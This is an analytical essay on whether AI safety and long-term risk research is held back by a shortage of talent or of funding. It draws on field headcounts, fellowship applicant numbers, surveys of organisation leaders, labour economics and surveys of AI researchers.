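# Talent and Funding Bottlenecks in Long-Term Risk Research

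## What long-term risk research is and how people enter it

Long-term risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently damage its prospects, and of how to prevent them. Its main subjects are advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics, nuclear war and global catastrophe in general. The field is small, and since about 2015 the people who work in it and its funders have argued over what keeps it small. By 2026, funders said they had money available but too few people to give it to, yet the field's training programmes were turning away thousands of applicants.

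In May 2026 a team lead at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, published an appeal for job applicants titled *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Grantmakers find, assess and recommend grants. The team lead estimated that a new one would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and wrote that with one fewer hire "those millions will just sit in an account for another year". Coefficient Giving had just extended the deadline because too few people had applied. One reader replied that he no longer passed such appeals on to friends because, in his experience, organisations plead for people, thousands of clever applicants put in the effort, and the organisations then want none of them.

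One round of a three-month policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, drew thousands of applications, according to a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In the same period, IAPS heard from only a few qualified candidates for a job helping to run the fellowship. Coefficient Giving was recruiting, and 80,000 Hours was recommending field-building (recruiting, training, funding and connecting people so that a research field grows) as a career. Both therefore had reason to stress the shortage, though less reason to invent the thousands of applications.

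### The field and its size

The most severe outcomes are called existential risks. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* uses the term for risks of human extinction or of "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity". Global catastrophic risk is a broader term that also covers worldwide disasters from which humanity might recover. Humanity might or might not recover from a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the same researchers tend to study both kinds of risk. One worry about AI is that people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Another is that a small group could use such systems to seize power and keep it. Someone could also use AI to design a pathogen, a risk where AI safety overlaps with biosecurity.

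Most of the field's people and money are now in AI safety. Some of this work is technical, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or working out how a neural network arrives at its output. The rest is policy, law and advocacy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated the full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full-time work) at each organisation. His total was about 1,100 FTE, with 604 in technical work at 67 active organisations and 500 in non-technical work at 49. He had estimated about 400 for 2022.

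The lists also show roughly where the work happens. The largest employer is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with 75 FTE across both kinds of work. The European AI Office has 50. Among the AI companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have 40 each and OpenAI has 25. University groups account for roughly 130 of the technical total, and nearly all have fifteen people or fewer. Most of the remainder work at nonprofits and a few start-ups, which range in size from METR, which measures what AI models can do (31 FTE), to one-person projects. Some entries are training programmes and shared offices, so even the technical figure is not purely a count of researchers.

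The total is a rough estimate. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. Readers were surprised at the low company figures, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40. McAleese counted teams that work on safety full time, and he acknowledged that this could miss many company staff who work on it part of the time. The count also misses academics who do relevant work under another label. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* likewise notes that the count covers only organisations that brand themselves as AI safety. It instead gives a figure of "a few thousand people" for all major AI risks, but doesn't explain how it was derived.

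Another reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. McAleese's estimate of technical researchers in 2016 rose from under 50 in the 2022 edition to over 100 in the 2025 edition, suggesting that the earlier count had missed people. If the current count is similarly incomplete, the true number of technical researchers would be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200. This inference is shaky because McAleese also changed his method. In the 2025 edition, he assigned each organisation its present staff count for every year since its founding, which inflates the estimates for early years even if the 2022 edition missed no one.

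A better reason to suspect an undercount comes from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people whom BlueDot has reached now hold full-time AI safety jobs. If that figure and McAleese's total of 1,100 were both right, people who had passed through BlueDot would make up about nine-tenths of the field, which is hard to believe of a course provider that started only in 2021. Either the field is a good deal larger than 1,100 or BlueDot defines an AI safety job more loosely than McAleese does, and probably both are true.

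Older and newer estimates do not settle the size of the field. In January 2023, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours estimated in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* that around 400 people worked directly on existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. He guessed that another 800 worked in complementary roles, but was highly uncertain about that figure. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has since written that the organisation commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) but that they remain unpublished. For the companies alone, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people at most, though still more than McAleese found. A range of 1,100 to perhaps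 3,000 people in 2025 seems fair, and it is wide mostly because estimates differ on whom to include.

### From first hearing to supervising others

A university group is a likely place for a computer science student to first hear of long-term risk research. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked several hundred people in the field to name, without prompting, the four strongest influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The answers are self-reported, and the survey reached only people who had entered the field. Nobody knows how many others attended the same meetings and went on to something else. This stage costs little per person because it relies on student organisers'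 spare time and a little central support. For example, Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, had three employees until the spring of 2026.

Next she takes a course, often BlueDot's, in which participants work through a curriculum and discuss it in online seminars. This stage grows easily because it mainly requires time from discussion leaders, who need not be researchers. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people with a staff of seven.

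Then she applies for a fellowship, a paid programme, usually a few months long, in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. MATS, one of the leading fellowships in AI safety, began as a part-time project of some Stanford students; IAPS and Horizon run fellowships for people aiming at policy work. This stage takes more resources than the earlier ones, because a fellow needs a stipend and regular hours from someone who could otherwise be doing research. The programme also has to select its fellows. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview that draws here on its author's unpublished research, and a few receive thousands of applications per cohort. Reviewers have very little time for each application. Even at ten minutes each, 3,000 applications would take 500 hours, or about three months of one assessor's full-time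 work, before any interviews.

Although research programmes are selective, the same overview expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish one in 2026, and Kairos and Constellation, another field-building organisation, put the figure at around 2,000. Even if some fellows complete two programmes, that is about twice the entire workforce on McAleese's lists. When these fellows look for a first post, they find that some openings draw hundreds of applicants. 80,000 Hours says that only a small fraction of applicants typically have what the employer wants, and that those few tend to hold several offers. An employer who takes on our student pays her salary, spends staff time on the hiring round, and commits a more experienced colleague to guiding her. Many policy posts also require her to be in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular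 degree.

She could also live on a grant for a while instead of working for an employer. The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. No organisation then has to pay to hire her, but she has to find her own guidance, and someone at the fund still has to read her application.

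After some years she may begin to set her own research agenda, which means deciding which questions are worth working on and breaking them into projects that she and others can finish. People in the field call this ability research taste. This stage takes more of her own time than anyone else's, and it needs a funder willing to back a direction before it has results. For the supply of people, she counts as a senior researcher once she can do this without supervision and can supervise others, because she can then be a mentor. Each hour she spends mentoring a fellow is an hour away from her own research. Some people specialise in supervision and become research managers, who keep several researchers' projects on course. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher.

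Many people enter the field without following this sequence. Organisations can hire for finance and legal work from outside the field. Few fellowships are meant for generalists, who run programmes, operations or whole organisations; Kairos and Constellation estimate that there will be about 300 non-research fellows in 2026. Because most fellowships select for research skill, personal connections may be the most promising way in for generalists. Coefficient Giving has hired some of its grantmakers straight from university. Location also matters. One reader of the overview objected that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to applicants everywhere are for technical people.

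Philanthropy pays for much of this, and most of the philanthropic money comes from a handful of donors. Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and expects to give around $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest whose figures are often best guesses from public information. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million in 2025 through rounds in which temporary recommenders assess the applications. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $3 million. BlueDot began making small, quick grants in 2026.

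### Where the supply could be stuck

A shortage at any of these points would hold back everything after it, and people in the field have blamed five different shortages. They disagree about which is the binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would raise the field's output most while more of the others would add little.

Interest means willingness to do the work at the pay, status and career risk on offer, and someone can approve of the work without being willing to do it on those terms. Interest also varies by role. Most participants in Kairos's fellowship for building university groups have so far gone on to pursue research, although their experience suited them to field-building. The median technical post pays more, and a published paper looks better on a CV than helping to organise a fellowship. AI companies can pay millions of dollars to the people they most want.

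The bottleneck could instead be a shortage of skills. An employer may have many eager applicants but still not find one who can run a project alone, or one who understands both machine learning and legislation. There could also be a shortage of supervision, where people have the aptitude but no senior researcher has time to train them.

Selection could also be at fault. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance, so hurried reviewers are bound to reject people who would have done well. The overview also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. The remaining applicants may have been too weak, or reviewers may have been unable to tell which of them were good enough.

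Money is the last of the five, and a shortage of it is hard to observe. The reader who had stopped forwarding job appeals to his friends also named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The team lead at Coefficient Giving declined to discuss particular groups but gave general reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. Some want to depend less on a single donor, and some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. Others are waiting for a grantmaker to have time to assess them, and meanwhile they run short of money just as they would if no donor wanted to fund them.

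## What it means for talent or funding to be the binding constraint

An employer who can't fill a post and a donor who can't find a good project have different problems, but both may say that the field lacks talent. Benjamin Todd proposed a more precise definition in 80,000 Hours' 2015 article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. He wrote that a type of talent constrains a cause if one more paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. This definition applies to each type of talent separately, so a field can be talent-constrained for some skills and not for others.

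Todd was writing for effective altruists, who until then had mostly asked where to donate. Many had chosen to "earn to give", taking a well-paid job and giving away much of the income. He thought too many were doing this, because donations could not easily produce progress in several of the causes they cared about, including AI safety. Two research centres, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had just raised large academic grants, and he thought they might not find good people for all their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. In vegan advocacy, by contrast, Todd had heard that charities had plenty of enthusiastic volunteers but could not afford to hire them.

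Most of this evidence compares the money available with the proposals funders liked. It doesn't show what one more researcher would have achieved, which is the other half of the definition. Todd had a little evidence on that from biomedical research, where 80,000 Hours had asked four professors how much annual funding they would trade for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions.

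### The definition in economic terms

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal product. Let *a* be the extra progress from one more worker with a given skill, *b* the extra progress from one more dollar, and *w* the worker's salary in dollars. The field is talent-constrained for that skill when *a* is much larger than *w* × *b*.

Todd also defined the constraint in terms of elasticities, the percentages by which output rises when each input rises by 1%. A field is talent-constrained when 1% more workers with the skill would raise output much more than 1% more money for paying such workers at market rates. If the field has *n* of these workers, 1% more of them adds 0.01 × *n* × *a*, and 1% more money for their salaries adds 0.01 × *n* × *w* × *b*. The ratio is again *a* to *w* × *b*, so the two definitions agree.

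In a textbook labour market the gap could not last. If an organisation can always hire a worker by paying a salary, a donation of that size must be worth at least as much to it as the worker. A field can be talent-constrained only if hiring takes a long time or requires paying well above the going salary. Todd accepted that "there's always some conversion rate between money and talent", and wrote that an employer in a talent-constrained cause might have to pay unusually high salaries or wait a long time for people to train.

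### A worked example

Suppose every junior researcher in a field needs a quarter of a senior researcher's time and $150,000 a year. The field has 10 seniors, 100 people capable of junior work, and $9 million a year to spend on junior posts. The number of junior posts is then the smallest of three numbers: four times the number of seniors, the number of capable juniors, and the money divided by $150,000.

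| Situation | Posts that supervision allows | Posts that money allows | Actual junior posts | Capable juniors without a post | Unspent money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seniors, 100 juniors, $9m | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | $3m |
| $1m more | 40 | 66 | 40 | 60 | $4m |
| 10 more juniors | 40 | 60 | 40 | 70 | $3m |
| 1 more senior | 44 | 60 | 44 | 56 | $2.4m |
| 15 seniors | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | none |
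| 16 seniors | 64 | 60 | 60 | 40 | none |
| 16 seniors and $600,000 more | 64 | 64 | 64 | 36 | none |

At the start, the field has more capable juniors than it will employ and more money than it can spend. Another $1 million would go unspent, and another ten juniors would only lead to more rejections. One more senior would add four posts, which the field can already fund. By Todd's definition, this field is talent-constrained for seniors but not for juniors, so attracting newcomers would help only if some of them eventually became seniors.

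With 15 seniors, money is a binding constraint too. A sixteenth senior adds nothing because there is no money for four more juniors, and $600,000 adds nothing without the sixteenth senior, but together they would add four posts. Because neither input helps when added alone, someone applying Todd's definition would oddly conclude that neither was holding the field back.

The value of a senior also depends on whether we are considering gaining one or losing one. With 15 seniors and $9 million, one more senior adds no posts, but losing one would eliminate four. A leader might therefore put a very high value on keeping a colleague but have little use for another just like her.

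Real fields are less rigid than this. A senior can supervise a fifth junior by giving everyone less time, and some juniors need hardly any help. More of most inputs therefore helps somewhat even when another input is scarcer, so it is more useful to ask how much each would help.

### Why higher pay may not cure a shortage

The organisations in the example could use their spare $3 million to offer seniors more money. But if only ten people can do the job, the organisations can only bid them away from one another. Each senior might earn $300,000 more. Spending would rise from $6 million to $9 million, but the number of junior posts would stay at forty.

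Economists have described the same problem in government support for science. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, Romer (2001) notes that if scientists are the only input, spending on research equals the number of scientists multiplied by their average wage. When their number cannot change, a subsidy that makes firms want more scientists only raises the wage. A firm that wins a grant can still hire, but only by taking scientists from other firms.

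Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found in US wage data that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields related to defence. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimate that the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP, raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well such spending works may be 30 to 50% too high because part of the money went into higher pay. He added that firms without federal support also have to pay the higher wages, so they do less research.

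More recent evidence also points to a weak response. *Defensive Hiring* uses the stock-market value of US patents from 1970 to 2019 as a stand-in for what inventors gain from research. When the average value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents there rose by only 0.14%. For the years since 1996, the figure was 0.07%. If the first figure held for large changes too, doubling the reward would attract about 10% more inventors. A patent's value is an imperfect measure of the inventor's reward, though, because much of it may go to the employer.

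Higher pay should be more effective in long-term risk research than in American physics. The field of long-term risk research is tiny, so it can recruit from the far larger number of people who already work in software, machine learning or public policy. Romer found that supply responded well where such a pool existed. Between 1986 and 1995, American universities increased the number of natural science and engineering doctorates they awarded each year to US citizens from about 8,000 to around 10,000, while doubling the number they awarded to foreigners from 4,500 to 9,000.

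Todd doubted that outsiders could fill the gap in AI safety. He wrote that raising salaries would not help much, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested. He also thought the work was hard to monitor. An employer who paid ordinary computer scientists who don't care about existential risk to study the dangers of AI could hardly tell from day to day whether they were making progress, and the researchers might struggle to guess which lines of work mattered most to the employer. Todd argued that, in practice, only people who care deeply about the subject are worth hiring, so the relevant supply is much smaller than the number of good computer scientists. This worry is reasonable for open-ended research, but it seems weaker for jobs such as building a test of what a model can do, where a manager can check the result.

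Raising salaries to attract new people can also mean paying existing staff more. 80,000 Hours' 2018 article *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* gives the example of an employer with ten equally paid staff who raises salaries by 10% to attract one more. If the staff earn $100,000 each, the employer pays the new person $110,000 and spends another $100,000 on raises for the other ten, so the hire costs $210,000 in total.

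Leaders of effective altruist organisations gave similar reasons in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), which asked what they might do if they tried to spend more on attracting people. Five of the sixteen answers mentioned the cost of raising existing salaries or the resentment that not raising them would cause. One leader guessed that paying 50% more would bring in about 10% more hires and raise total costs by about 30%. This is a single guess, but it implies a response nearly as weak as the one in the patent data. Others said that suitable people barely existed, or that the difficulty was in coming to trust and train them. One leader, however, would have raised salaries and spent more on recruiting, because many good candidates probably didn't know about the jobs.

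Romer also thought that science students responded weakly to rises in pay partly because they didn't know about the jobs on offer. His research assistant began applications to 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering, and none supplied information on its graduates' salaries, even when he asked again. Seven of ten business schools included this information in their application packs.

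Romer proposed subsidising the supply of scientists rather than the demand for them. He suggested training grants to universities, exams that measure undergraduates' achievement objectively, and a new type of fellowship for graduate students. In long-term risk research, a grant that lets an organisation hire more researchers subsidises demand, while a fellowship that trains newcomers subsidises supply. Subsidising supply works only if the people trained can do the scarce job. In the worked example, a programme that produced another 50 capable juniors would leave 110 without posts instead of 60.

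### What 80,000 Hours corrected in 2018

By 2018, 80,000 Hours thought its talk of "talent gaps" had confused people, and that this was partly its own fault. Its main correction was that problem areas usually lack specific skills rather than talent in general. For work on AI, it listed four groups:

- machine-learning researchers who understood safety, especially any who could do field-defining work
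- operations staff able to run a small nonprofit or an academic institute
- researchers able to bring order to strategy and policy questions that nobody had yet framed clearly
- policy experts who could work in influential government positions and were dedicated to the issue

Even a brilliant applicant might fit none of the roles that are hard to fill. 80,000 Hours pointed out that a role is often hard to fill because it has a very specific requirement, so a "talent gap" may even be evidence that most people can't easily contribute.

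The surveys of leaders support this. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), respondents chose up to six types of talent that their organisations would need over the next five years. Twenty chose operations, 20 chose management and 19 chose generalist researchers. Only two chose philosophers, probably because the movement already had so many. These preferences don't prove that a shortage of any particular skill is the binding constraint, but they do suggest that "talent" is too general a term to guide what people should study.

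80,000 Hours also argued that an organisation can be short of both money and skilled people, or of neither. An organisation with plenty of money may lack management time or ideas about what to do next, in which case more money or applicants wouldn't help much. Several organisations in the 2018 survey reported being constrained by neither. Another organisation might be short of both because it has a simple programme that it could expand with little extra management, but only by hiring a lot of expensive staff with a rare skill. 80,000 Hours suggested looking for other bottlenecks too, including political support and poor coordination between the people already involved. Todd had already come across another bottleneck in 2015, when some funders held back from AI safety because they doubted that the research could make progress. They wanted a demonstration, which more money or applicants would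 not have provided.

A talent shortage also does not make jobs easy to get. 80,000 Hours estimated that a typical application process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants. An organisation three times as keen to hire as average might still accept only 3 to 30%, so most applicants would be rejected. 80,000 Hours recommended keeping a good backup plan, but also said that people often rule themselves out of jobs they would have been a good fit for.

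Under a rival definition that was also in use, an organisation is talent-constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. This makes the answer depend on what the person could earn elsewhere. 80,000 Hours compared an organisation that needs a chief operating officer with one that needs a community organiser. Both hires might add equal value, but the best community organisers usually earn much less in the private sector and so would have less to donate. The second organisation would then count as more talent-constrained only because its candidates would earn less elsewhere. Todd's definition avoids this problem because it compares the worker with the salary for the job rather than with the donations the worker could have made.

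The last correction was that shortages change over time. By 2018, some positions that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were attracting so many good applicants that employers could not choose between the best ones. Organisations usually describe what they need over the next year or so, while someone deciding what to study needs to think 5 to 20 years ahead. Slow training is one reason higher pay doesn't end a shortage, and it also means that people who respond to today's shortage may finish training after it has ended.

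### Asking leaders to trade hires against donations

Todd had suggested measuring the balance by asking leaders how they would trade extra funding against potential hires. 80,000 Hours tried this in August 2017, mainly at a meeting of effective altruist leaders in Oakland, California. The 38 participants were mostly senior staff at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute, the charity evaluator GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. They thought of a typical recent hire and named the payment they would have needed to be indifferent to that person being unavailable for anyone to hire for another three years.

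80,000 Hours repeated the survey in June 2018, with 37 respondents, but this time asked leaders to imagine the hire "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". The typical junior roles were research assistant, events organiser, administrator and web developer, and the senior ones included director of research and chief executive.

In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worked with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism to survey 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run community-building organisations and projects. Rethink Priorities asked them to imagine a typical hiring round and name the payment that would make them indifferent between filling the post and leaving it empty.

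| Survey | What leaders put a price on | Type of average | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2017 | A recent hire arriving three years later | Median | $250,000 | $1 million |
| 80,000 Hours, 2018 | A recent hire stopping work for three years | Median | $450,000 | $3 million |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | A hire compared with an empty post | Mean | $272,222 | $1.45 million |

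These figures can't show whether the shortage has eased. The 2024 averages are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, so comparing them with the earlier medians would be a mistake. The 2018 means were about $1 million for a junior hire and $7.4 million for a senior one, but those leaders were estimating the cost of losing an existing employee for three years. Even the trend from 2017 to 2018 is unclear, because the medians rose while the means fell slightly, and losing an employee also means losing her training, which is worse than a new hire starting late.

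The questions also don't make clear whether leaders should subtract the salary they would save. Spread over three years, the 2017 junior median is about $83,000 a year. If leaders had already subtracted the salary, this is a large premium and the junior posts fit Todd's definition. If they hadn't, it may not be much more than the person cost to employ. The senior figures are high enough that the ambiguity matters less.

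In 2017, 80,000 Hours also asked a question that comes closer to Todd's elasticities but got less attention. Eighteen leaders estimated how much more good their organisation would do over three years with twice the funding, and how much more with twice the pool of applicants, adjusted for quality. The median answers were 28% for funding and 40% for applicants. By these estimates, extra applicants would help more, but extra funding would still help, unlike in the worked example, where it had no effect. The comparison isn't exact, because twice as many applicants might not mean twice as many staff.

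Respondents also rated talent as the tighter constraint on a scale from 0 to 4. In 2018 the average was 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding, up from 2.6 and 1.1 in 2017. I'd put more weight on these milder answers than on the estimates in the millions of dollars, because they don't require anyone to put a dollar value on a colleague.

80,000 Hours also asked about adding people rather than keeping them. In 2018, 18 leaders estimated what Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay for one more person of a given kind to join the community. The median was $2.5 million for someone able to get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and $950,000 for someone able to get a policy research job at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working on catastrophic biological risks. 80,000 Hours warned that the answers depended on what respondents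 thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have imagined it cutting that year's grants to similar work, and others giving slightly less to global health in thirty years.

The 2024 survey gives some reason to think that money still mattered. Leaders were asked to imagine a new funder who would support them until an extra dollar did less than half as much good as it currently did. Rethink Priorities found that, on this basis, the organisations at the forum could together use another $86.25 million over the next year. The median was $5 million per organisation, and the total and mean imply that eleven organisations answered. So leaders who put a high value on filling their posts also reported a lot of room for more funding. The threshold was generous, though, since it allowed an extra dollar to do barely half as much good as at present. Leaders also had no reason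 to name a small sum, because the funder was hypothetical.

### How far to trust the answers

No one in these surveys had to pay the sums they named, and many answered quickly. In 2017, several people inverted their answers to one of the harder questions, giving 1/*x* where they meant *x*. A single outlier raised that year's mean for senior hires from $3.6 million to $7.6 million. The answers in 2018 ranged from $380,000 at the 10th percentile to $20 million at the 90th, and some respondents may have had the previous year's published results in mind. In 2024, respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and several said they might have answered differently with more time.

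A high figure can also mean that a leader has little use for more money, not that the hire is extraordinarily productive. With ten seniors and $3 million unspent, the field in the worked example would lose four posts if one senior left, and no donation could make up for it. Its leaders would have to name an infinite sum. The field would correctly count as short of seniors under Todd's definition, but the sum would not measure how much a senior achieves. 80,000 Hours acknowledged the related problem that it had not asked respondents to consider what else donors could do with the money. A leader with ample funds might still know of another organisation that badly needed the donation.

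The respondents came from organisations that effective altruists had founded or that the organisers knew, and many had posts to fill. Only 10 of the 2018 respondents were classed as working on the long-term future, alongside 8 in research on priorities and methods, 7 in movement building and several in animal welfare or global poverty. The organisers of the 2024 forum chose attendees with a particular focus on funding decisions and on effective altruism's public image. The three surveys therefore overlap with long-term risk research, but none is a survey of that field. They also left out people who never got a job, who might have given a different account of the shortage.

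The most debated objection was that organisations were hiring slowly and turning away people who seemed qualified, even though their leaders valued a junior hire at hundreds of thousands of dollars. 80,000 Hours replied that leaders had valued people they had already found, trained and come to trust. The next hire would be worth less, because senior staff would have to spend time on the search and training, and the person might still not work out. It added that an organisation could therefore value its recent recruits highly without making further hiring its top priority. A small team can also absorb only a few newcomers at once, so it may care a great deal about getting the best candidate and still have no room for another.

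The 2024 results lend this some support. On average, leaders valued their first choice at $88,737 more than their second for a junior post, and $455,278 more for a senior one. The median value they placed on hiring their second choice for a junior post, rather than leaving it empty, was $95,000. Rethink Priorities noted that this may be close to what it costs to make a hire, in which case hiring the second choice would often not be worthwhile. An organisation could then value the person it hired highly and still be right to reject the other applicants.

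I think the reply explains the slow hiring, but it also makes the figures weaker evidence of a talent constraint. Suppose a recruit would add $500,000 worth of progress, but finding and training her would take senior time that could have produced $450,000 worth of other work. The organisation gains only $50,000 from hiring her, before paying her salary. A donation doesn't take up senior time in this way, so the demands on senior time that explain slow hiring also make an extra worker less valuable compared with extra money. 80,000 Hours itself advised readers not to change their views very much in response to the answers. In May 2019 it added that the precise numbers were not a reliable guide for job seekers, funders or employers.

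It would be more useful to ask organisations about things they can check, such as how long their posts stay empty, how their pay compares with other employers', and how many rejected applicants they would have hired with a larger budget. It would help to ask separately how many they would have hired if another supervisor had been available.

The most recent statement of the consensus comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people the organisers describe as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers' summary says attendees broadly agreed that talent, not funding, was the binding constraint on AI safety. This claim comes from memos that attendees wrote for one another, and the summary does not include how many memos supported or contradicted it. The organisers had also surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to the publication of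 their answers. The published questions covered the level of risk, when very capable AI might arrive and where more resources should go, but none required attendees to choose between talent and funding.

Well-informed people kept writing this down without a prompt, which is still some evidence. But the organisers accepted a reader's criticism that the guests leaned towards one cluster of views, and people who share an outlook may also share a mistaken diagnosis. The summary also doesn't define "talent". Survey respondents could choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, and advocacy and policy came near the top. One attendee wanted field-building to concentrate on experienced people who could start and lead organisations, and thought that most existing fellowships served as internship programmes for the AI companies.

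## How many researchers want to do this work

Todd argued in 2015 that AI safety was short of talent, partly because few people were interested in the research. Whether that was right, and whether it still is, depends on what counts as interest. A machine-learning professor can say in a survey that the world needs more safety research and then return to her own subject. If a funder offers money for such research, she may spend a week on a proposal, especially if the work is close to what she already does. Giving up her current line of work is a much bigger step, because she would lose the standing she has built there and might have to accept lower pay.

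Surveys measure whether researchers approve of this work, and open calls for proposals measure whether they are willing to apply for funding to do it. There is much less evidence on how willing they are to switch research topics, and the best of it comes from American biomedical research.

### What AI researchers tell surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025) described the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six venues in 2022, found email addresses for 20,066 and offered them $50 to take part. Of the 1,329 people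 who answered a question on how much society should prioritise AI safety research, 70% said more or much more than it does now.

The share of researchers who wanted more safety research was 47% in 2016, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), whose own survey of machine-learning researchers found 68%. In AI Impacts' latest survey, published in September 2026, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024, so they can't reflect the warnings from AI company staff that were widely reported in the weeks before the article.

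Support rose by about 20 points between the first two surveys and has hardly changed since. The steady results still suggest growing support, because each survey asked for a comparison with the current level of priority, which was rising. By McAleese's count, the field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, though respondents may not have known this.

Far more researchers support safety research than work on it. If 70% of the 21,800 authors wanted more safety research, that would be about 15,000 people, or 25 times the 604 technical staff on McAleese's lists. Most of the 15,000 presumably don't want to do the research themselves.

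They may also have different research in mind. The 2023 questionnaire defined AI safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. Its examples included long-term existential risks, but also interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its output), formal verification and policy research on maximising the public benefits of AI. Some respondents saw an extra example about measuring bias in models, which made no detectable difference to their answers. A researcher who worries mainly about deepfakes could easily want more safety research under this definition. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

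Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is compatible with AI Impacts' finding that about half of its respondents put at least a 10% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, since people can take a risk seriously without it being their main concern. But the 3% figure matters for recruitment if Todd was right that only people who care deeply about the subject are worth hiring. Three per cent of the 21,800 authors would be about 650 people. The samples differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a field hiring only people whose main concern was existential risk would have a small pool to draw on, and some of those people already work in the field.

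AI Impacts came closer to asking about interest in another part of the 2023 survey. It summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Making such systems do what people want is known as the alignment problem. Of those who answered, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, which matters more than the other two answers to someone choosing a research topic.

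These surveys had response rates of only 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. People who care about AI risk may be more likely to reply, which would inflate the approval figures. Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias in 2023 and found none large enough to change the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so the survey had not mainly reached people already committed to the issue, but this is also a reason for caution about how much their approval means. The surveys' funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also pay for safety research. The 2024 sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

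### Who applies when there is money

The Future of Life Institute launched its first research programme in 2015 with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy. It received nearly 300 applications and gave about $7 million to 37 projects, so roughly one applicant in eight succeeded.

Eight years later, in December 2023, OpenAI announced a programme of similar size. Its Superalignment Fast Grants offered $10 million for research on how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Jan Leike, who then co-led the team behind the programme, reported about 2,700 applications, fewer than 2% of them successful, and 50 awards worth $9.9 million. The average award was a little under $200,000 in both programmes, but OpenAI's attracted about nine times as many applications.

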